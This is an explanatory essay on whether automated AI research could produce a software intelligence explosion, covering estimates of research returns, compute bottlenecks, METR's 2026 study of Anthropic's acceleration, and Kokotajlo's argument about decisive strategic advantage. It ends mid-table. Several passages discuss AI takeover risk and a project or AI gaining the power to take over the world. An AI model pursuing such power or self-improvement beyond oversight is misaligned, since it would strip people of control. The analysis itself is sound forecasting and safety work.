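The example exaggerates how much *r* matters over the first few doublings. With β at 1, an *r* of 1.3 means that doubling the software makes research about 2.5 times as fast, which twice as many copies of the same researcher couldn't achieve unless they were also smarter. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses much smaller exponents, with β at 0.25 in the middle case. If the first doubling again takes 4 months, then under their middle estimate of how much extra labour helps, five doublings take about 18 months at *r* = 1.3 and 24 months at *r*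 = 0.7. On those numbers, the speed-up on the day automation arrives matters more for the first year or two than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

The table's result for *r* = 1.3 is also odd, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 21 months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by placing a ceiling on software and letting *r* fall steadily to zero as software approaches it. An *r* that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling (counted in doublings), so even a real explosion would eventually slow down.

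### Estimating *r*

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of *r* come from the human kind. If software improves at a steady rate while the research workforce also grows at a steady rate, the additional researchers must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty. In that case

*r* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research input

where both rates are logarithmic. For example, if efficiency triples each year while staff grows 2.4-fold, *r* is ln(3) / ln(2.4), or about 1.25.

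This calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, although they also had far more chips to work with each year. Cunningham and colleagues also count compute for experiments as a research input. That compute has been growing about threefold a year. In the figures they use, staff numbers and software efficiency have grown at the same rate, which gives an estimate of 1.

Tadepalli collects several published estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

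| Estimate | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency trends in several fields | none | 1–4 |

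Most of these ranges include 1. They also measure somewhat different things, and the adjustments can matter more than the data. Davidson and Houlden's figure shows this well, because they publish every step:

1. They start from 1.4, which Epoch AI measured for image recognition.
2. They double it to 2.8, because efficient training also allows for smarter models, and smarter researchers are worth more than extra copies.
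3. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the initial training.
4. They lower it to 3, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments.
5. They lower it to 1.7, because past researchers also kept finding algorithms that work only on larger hardware. An OpenAI measurement that allows for this has efficiency in image recognition doubling every 16 months instead of every 9.
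6. They lower it to 1.2, because the easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI can do all the research.

The doubling in step 2 relies on toy experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without the doubling, the result would be about 0.6. As a check, Davidson and Houlden also calculate *r* from only the falling cost of running models and get a value between 1 and 2, but this leaves out the deductions in steps 4 to 6. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects these uncertainties and implies about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after automation, at least initially.

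### What fixed hardware does to research

The analysis so far assumes that research progress depends on labour and that limited compute at most lowers *r*. Many people who doubt that an explosion could happen think compute matters much more. They argue that AI research relies on experiments, so a million brilliant researchers sharing one data centre would spend most of their time waiting for results.

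Economists express this idea with a *constant-elasticity production function*. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

*Y* = [½ · *K*^ρ + ½ · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, all set to 1 at today's level. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). Labour can largely replace compute when σ is above 1, but progress requires both when σ is below 1.

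To find the limit, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow forever. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, and *Y* approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(−1/ρ). An elasticity of 0.67 corresponds to ρ = −0.5, so the ceiling is 2², or 4. Finite amounts of labour give less:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 6.0-fold | 32-fold |
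| 0.67 | 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |

The ceiling limits the speed of progress, and progress slows again after nearing that limit because ideas keep getting harder to find and extra labour no longer makes up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, growth can explode only if ideas become *easier* to find as software improves. That condition is hard to believe, because it would mean human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

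Researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. That would put the ceiling at roughly sixfold, and they expected an explosion at that elasticity to end before software became ten times as efficient. But AI laboratories are not much like factories, and nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

### Two estimates from the same four laboratories

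Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade. If laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

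Measured this way, it is 2.58. Labour replaces compute easily, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with near-frontier experiments as the second input, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this change, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

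So the same data suggest that compute is either barely a bottleneck or a nearly absolute one. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They have somewhat better data for the raw-compute version, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, which instead fell sharply.

The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if it were wrong by the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, both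 estimates could be wrong. The near-frontier estimate would be affected most, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

One of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, which calculates compute prices differently, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. This crosses the theoretical dividing line and implies a ceiling on the pace of research. But with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 puts that ceiling at around 325 times today's pace, so an explosion could still speed up research greatly before the ceiling had much effect.

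### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck objection

Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that a bottleneck is possible but thinks that figures from the rest of the economy greatly overstate it. Those figures usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Bottlenecks tend to look weaker in estimates over longer periods, because businesses learn to organise production around whatever is plentiful. That takes factories years, but it might take fast-thinking AI researchers days or weeks.

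Davidson's argument about experiments is more specific to AI. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments isn't really fixed. This doesn't help if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because the frontier moves up with efficiency. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

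That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, but weaker evidence against a partial one. The research workforce multiplied over the same years, which could have hidden a slowdown from having fewer large experiments. And if much of the measured progress came from algorithms that help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then progress kept up partly because training runs grew.

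Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. An elasticity of 0.67 means trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only four times as fast as today's few thousand people. He thinks they could do far better by designing smaller experiments, stopping failed ones early and removing waste from every part of the system.

Interviews with AI researchers suggest the same. Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario guessed they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The production function above predicts that they would work 77% more slowly at an elasticity of 0.67, and 68% more slowly even at an elasticity of 1. The researchers have never been in this situation, but if their guesses are anywhere near right, then compute has too much weight in the formula, or labour replaces it fairly well, or both.

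Davidson himself guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, the exact value hardly matters until research labour has grown around 100,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This is a demanding definition of an explosion, and much smaller gains would still be very disruptive.

### Training time and data

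Training a new model can also take months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs instead of improving models. In one version of Forethought's simulation, training has to become twice as fast each time the pace of software progress doubles. Acceleration is slightly more gradual in that version, but the main results barely change.

A shortage of data might be harder to get around. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. It seems that developers can benefit from filtering web text only once. If the remaining gains have to come from human experts who write and check examples, a million AIs doing research on fixed hardware would still have to wait for those experts.

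One reply is that better algorithms mostly help a model learn more from the same data, as Anson Ho and colleagues argued in their study of 231 language models. Another is that AI can make the data. AI systems could help build many more of the tasks used in *reinforcement learning*, where a model practises and a program scores its attempts.

The second reply works best where a program can check the answer, such as when code has to run faster. A business strategy or a choice of research direction is hard to score. Practice also uses compute. Davidson and Houlden concede that developers may have to spend significant compute generating good data, which they didn't have to do in the past. To that extent, replacing human data with AI-generated data relieves a data shortage but increases the demand for chips.

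Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress because the loop requires only the abilities that AI research uses. AI could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and algorithm design, but slowly at messier work. That would look unimpressive in economic statistics, but it might still be an explosion in the areas that matter for building the next system.

Unevenness *within* AI research has the opposite effect. Suppose two processes each use half of a developer's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.8 times. Even if it became infinitely efficient, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI learns to improve the other process too.

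### Three attempts to put numbers on it

**Davidson and Houlden** simulate what happens after full automation. They suppose that AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but research speeds up only about 15-fold in their model. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate work and compete for compute. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, a larger gain because faster thinking causes no duplication. Surveys of researchers gave similar or somewhat higher figures for the overall speed-up, and Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a middle value of 8.

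They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, with half of the progress coming from software and half from compute. Three such years would multiply effective compute about a thousandfold.

Most of the effect comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress becomes and stays 8 times as fast, one year contains eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of progress overall. Even if *r* were 0.7, and progress therefore slowed from the first day, the same initial speed-up would fit nearly two years of progress into one. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe, and it uses an elasticity of 1, which imposes no ceiling. Davidson said in his reply to the bottleneck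 objection that this value is probably a bit too high.

**Cunningham and colleagues** ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 7 points when software becomes three times as efficient. Research inputs have had to roughly triple for each tripling of efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if those 7 points roughly triple research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

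They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its programming agent in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

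Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. They also think the value of a point is rising. They model this value as the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. At the top of that range, a laboratory would pass the 15% threshold once running AI took about half of its research budget. At the bottom, it would never quite reach the threshold. The range comes from 2023 data. Laboratories don't publish the spending share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

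**Tadepalli** drops the assumption that AI does all the research, and has humans do the tasks that AI can't. For an explosion to happen, AI has to run on less compute, or the fixed chips will support too few AI researchers. It also has to take over new kinds of task quickly enough, or the remaining human work will slow research too much.

Each front has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. The value is 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Tadepalli derives the capability value from the growth of METR's time horizons, assuming that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that humans still had to do. In 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible ranges, *r* was above 1 for efficiency in 56%, for capability in 85%, and for both in 49%.

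The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, which sceptics worry about most.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the three calculations concern different situations. Davidson and Houlden start after AI has taken over the research, and they count a large gain whether or not it sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues look at laboratories where people still direct most of the work, so a slightly better model makes only a modest difference. Tadepalli extends recent trends indefinitely and asks whether they would eventually accelerate. One can consistently believe that the loop is too weak today, that it might become strong enough, and that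 full automation would bring several years' progress in one year even if the loop stayed too weak.

They also treat scarce hardware differently, and none of them tests the possibility that experiments are a nearly absolute bottleneck. If Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate is right, Davidson and Houlden's speed-ups are much too large and Tadepalli's 49% is too high. If their raw-compute estimate is right, fixed hardware would slow progress only a little. With the evidence this evenly split, a chip shortage is a reason to expect slower progress after automation than if chips were plentiful, but not a good reason to expect progress to be slow in absolute terms.

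The calculations all depend on how fast software is improving, which nobody knows. Tadepalli finds that this number accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while the other five inputs together account for 24%. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws where software improves slowest, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is just as sensitive. Their 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead rises tenfold, as in Epoch AI's guess from the previous section, and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% they found is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If efficiency rises by half each year, roughly the rate they report at small scale, the threshold is over 40%. AI companies could narrow this range considerably by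 publishing how much compute they used to train their recent models and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, as Cunningham and colleagues ask them to do.

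## Reading the evidence on the actual pace in 2026

For most of 2026, outsiders trying to judge whether AI was already speeding up AI research had to rely on what the laboratories chose to publish. From 12 August to 29 October, METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon estimates, studied internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

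*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's text at length. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. The main result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's interpretation that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

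METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. Comparing October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Some members of its team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

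Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a separate Anthropic analysis within weeks.

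His reason is plausible, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although the companies do give it access and free use of their models. In a companion review published the same day, METR also criticised its host, concluding that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

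That finding bears on the second premise of the reassuring argument, that slow progress stays visible. The pace of progress doubled inside a company that publishes more than most about its own risks, and the company still understated the change in its public account.

### A faster rate or a single jump

Someone looking only at released models could instead conclude that Anthropic's progress took one large step with Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi was always sceptical of this conclusion but calls it a valid reading of the public data.

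A one-time jump and a faster steady pace are hard to tell apart from a single year's total. For example, if an index normally rises 10 points a year and one model adds another 9 at once, the index ends the year up 19 points, just as it would at a steady pace of 19 points a year. The next year, it would rise 10 points in the first case and 19 in the second.

METR had unpublished scores for three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. These scores also followed the faster line. Including them raised the estimate to METR's 1.9, from the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical documentation for the released model Haiku 5.5.

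Three models over a few months are better evidence than one, but they come from a single developer and don't rule out a temporary burst. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the first of them, Model 2, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month's progress, yet did far better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. The index may therefore miss some of the ability that speeds up research.

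Epoch's public index and METR's study measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The public index tracks the best models that people outside the companies can test. If a developer keeps its strongest systems for internal use, the public trend will lag behind that developer's actual pace.

METR's tests have become too easy for time horizons to provide a second check. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so measuring it requires some tasks that the model can do and some longer ones that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that this made an upper bound on its horizon difficult to estimate, so the apparent acceleration in horizons early in 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

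Both measures are also weighted towards tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a program or a marker can check. These are the easiest tasks for Anthropic to train its models on, so progress on them may be faster than on vaguer work such as choosing what to research. METR lists this among the reasons its figure might be too high.

Anthropic may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. If its normal pace was 25% higher than in the baseline period, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5. METR also gives reasons why the figure might be too low. According to the German version of its text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

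Revenue is a poor substitute for either measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI changes pace, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. For example, two companies of equal size growing 3.5-fold and 10-fold together grow 6.75-fold.

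### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number uncertain. At exactly 80%, AI would contribute 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and everything else 0.18. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

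Anthropic's staff estimate a much larger effect. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort. In its own survey of AI users that spring, METR (2026) had already said that the worst problem with such questions is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative ones accurately.

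With the exponents from Forethought's simulation, a real twelvefold gain for each researcher would multiply the company's pace by only 2.1 to 3.5. The lower figure (12^0.3) applies if the gain works like extra researchers, and the higher (12^0.5) if it works like faster thinking. The polls and METR's estimate are therefore closer than they look.

Records of how much code people write avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they don't measure how much each line is worth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's total output.

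In a simple model of this inference, research output is code^*s* × other work^(1−*s*), where *s* is the importance of coding. If *s* is 1/3, writing eight times as much code while other work stays the same doubles research output, since 8^(1/3) is 2. If *s* is 1/5, output rises by only about 50%.

The assumption about quality is the weak point. AI can produce long-winded code with very little effort, and a researcher who no longer has to write it by hand may keep code that would not have been worth writing before. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

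None of this evidence is strong, but the interviews, the polls and the code all support the same conclusion as the index. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### What the finding means for scarce hardware

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is the study's most important finding for anyone counting on a chip shortage, but it is easy to read too much into it. Anthropic's hardware was still growing, and METR found only that training compute didn't grow faster when progress sped up.

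Software must then have sped up by more than the index. Under Davidson and Houlden's even split, software and compute each contribute 0.5 units in a normal year. If the total rises to 1.9 and compute still contributes 0.5, software contributes 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. The ends of METR's interval would give 2.0 and 4.6 times.

That is hard to reconcile with the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which doesn't account for AI doing research. AI's role in research seems to be what changed at Anthropic. METR had thought a strong acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress had depended on ever more compute.

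However, AI assistants run on chips too. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, loosely guesses that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outside users. If Anthropic's acceleration came from giving its researchers vastly more AI labour, a chip shortage could still slow the company down by making that labour scarce.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress within the next 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding counts against the idea that experiments are *already* a nearly absolute bottleneck, but it doesn't show what would happen to a company that could get no more chips.

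### A doubled pace without an explosion

Progress can double in speed while the loop behind it remains too weak to sustain itself. Yudkowsky's *k* makes this clear. Let *n* be the rate at which software would improve from additional staff and chips alone, and let *k* be the further progress that each unit of progress causes by making AI a better researcher. That further progress causes more in turn, so the total rate is

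*n* + *kn* + *k*²*n* + … = *n* / (1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.5 this is 2*n*, so the pace has doubled. But each round of improvement is only half as large as the one that caused it, so the process would slow down without new staff and chips.

The table compares a developer whose staff and hardware keep growing with one whose staff and hardware have stopped growing. The second case uses the assumptions behind the earlier table of five doublings, with a first doubling that takes 4 months.

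| *k* | Pace while staff and chips grow, compared with no AI help | Time for a 32-fold software gain once they stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 100 months |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 81 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | 38 months |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 27 months |
| 1 | keeps accelerating | 20 months |

Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a gain of 9% per index point against a threshold of 15%, give a *k* of about 0.6. At that value, the pace would be 2.5 times as fast, close to the 2.8 times worked out above for software. The agreement is partly luck, because their 9% was probably too high and the formula gives a long-run rate that a company would take time to reach. Still, a loop somewhat below the threshold would produce roughly what METR measured.

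The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an intelligence explosion. If this is a claim about *k*, it puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make software progress at most 1.25 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with METR's figures, since even its low value of 1.3 for overall progress implies about 1.6 for software. If Naam is right about the size of the gap, then either most of Anthropic's acceleration came from something other than AI, or the index exaggerates it. Naam could still be right that no self-sustaining explosion has begun, and METR doesn't claim that one has.

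The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas point to the rising cost of research, while METR's main result is about speed. The pace can double even while each new advance costs more than the last, as long as companies have the money and chips to use far more AI labour every year. If the money and chips stop coming, the rising cost slows progress, and the right-hand column of the table applies.

The most important question now is whether *k* is rising. The staff polls are weak evidence that it is. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best model in October. If that took about four months, then at the 1.5 points a month that thezvi uses, productivity rose 12% per point over 6 points, which would put *k* at 0.8. A doubling within three months would put it past the threshold. People's casual guesses about their own productivity can't support a conclusion that large, but they do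 show that the difference between a loop that doubles the pace and one that runs away is small. Anthropic presumably has better figures of this kind that aren't public.

### How forecasters changed their views

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the project as her colleagues' work, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

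Forecasts had begun to shorten before that. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from earlier in 2026, raised its author's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The change came largely from unexpectedly strong results on big software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check. The index is also most reliable for this kind of work. The author called these guesses unstable.

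Todd has since extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures for the share of its research that AI leads. If that trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Thezvi's "naive extrapolation" is shorter, with less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without people. He thinks Anthropic is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme when it came out.

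These extrapolations assume that the last parts of research will be as easy to automate as the first. That is doubtful because, in Tadepalli's model, the tasks left to people can slow all the rest. A forecaster who takes METR's result seriously should expect full automation sooner than before, but one year of faster progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence for predicting the month it will happen.

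Paul Christiano's change of view is the most striking for anyone reassured by the prospect of a soft takeoff. By November 2026 Christiano, who wrote *Takeoff Speeds*, saw a material risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. This is one person's judgement, not a measurement. But a takeover that soon would almost certainly come before world output had doubled over any four-year interval, so a slow takeoff, as *Takeoff Speeds* defines it, would not have happened first.

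## Judging whether a small lead can become a decisive one

If every AI developer doubled its pace, as Anthropic seems to have done, a six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace. If they moved ten times as fast, it would equal five years. The reassuring argument assumes that many projects share in slow progress, so it matters whether such a lead can grow until the other projects become irrelevant.

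A small lead would become decisive if it gave the leader a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to take over the world if it chose to. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether a technology gives its holder this advantage depends on the holder's situation, since one that was enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be harder than destruction, because a country that can destroy its enemies but can't stop them from retaliating doesn't dominate them.

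### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that someone could gain this kind of power without any sudden jump in technology. Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world. His argument has four steps:

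1. *A thirty-year lead used to be enough.* Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany in 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A gap of that size gives the stronger side about a 90% chance of winning.
2. *Faster progress shortens the lead that someone needs.* At 10 times the pace, three years would be enough. At 100 times, it would take less than four months.
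3. *Secrets will not leak 10 to 100 times faster.* Spies and disloyal employees will still be people, working inside ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.
4. *A leader can afford to keep its discoveries to itself.* Investors, a parent company or a government can pay for years of research that earns nothing. When Kokotajlo wrote, DeepMind was losing something like a billion dollars a year.

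Kokotajlo argues that a project could get so far ahead without producing more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. In a simple model, each project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 60 secret ones, and each of nine rivals has 40. The rivals together have six times as many secrets as the leader, but each rival can use only 1,040 ideas, while the leader can use 1,060.

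The rivals could pool their secrets. Kokotajlo thinks such coalitions would be hard to form, because AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage, so power would not stay divided.

Attempts to keep technology secret have had mixed results historically. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out anyway. Kokotajlo replies that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. But he has since told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies.

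### What six months are worth

The second step of the argument relies on a multiplication:

value of a lead = length of the lead × speed-up

A lead's value is measured in years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo miscalculates it in his example of a leader whose one-year lead has narrowed to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the old pace, they are worth 5 to 50 years. They are worth at least thirty years only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

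The formula also takes the length of the lead as given. Suppose rivals now copy, steal or rediscover each of the leader's discoveries after six months. If that process speeds up too, the delay shrinks. The middle column below assumes that copying speeds up by the square root of the speed-up in research, so when research is 10 times as fast, copying is about 3 times as fast.

| Pace of research | Value if copying is no faster | Value if copying speeds up partly | Value if copying speeds up equally |
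|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 5 years | 1.6 years | 6 months |
| 100 times | 50 years | 5 years | 6 months |

In the last column, the leader gains nothing from the faster pace. Its rivals are only 18 days behind at 10 times the pace, and less than two days behind at 100 times the pace.

It is hard to say which column is closest to the truth. Recruiting a spy takes about as long as it ever did, but a trained model is a file. Whoever steals it gets the result of years of research at once, along with an automated researcher that can help explain how the model works. The thief may still lack its builders' practical knowledge, and in a fast takeoff a few months might not be enough to acquire it.

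### The mistake in the argument

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew the argument because it had treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught this error. Suppose a leader has 50 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 a year. The rivals need six months to catch up. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rivals find 1,000 a year and need about 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would now need 500 secret ideas.

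Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. This represents the case where every project keeps all its ideas secret and generates its own acceleration. If most of the acceleration comes from public research, that research is more like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks sharply.

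So the outcome depends on how much of the progress happens inside the leading project. In the example below, the leader is six months ahead when all research becomes ten times as fast. The leader uses everything its rivals discover and shares nothing. The table shows how long the rivals would need to reach the leader's current position.

| Share of progress made by the leader | Just after the speed-up | One year later | Two years later |
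|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 18 days | 18 days | 18 days |
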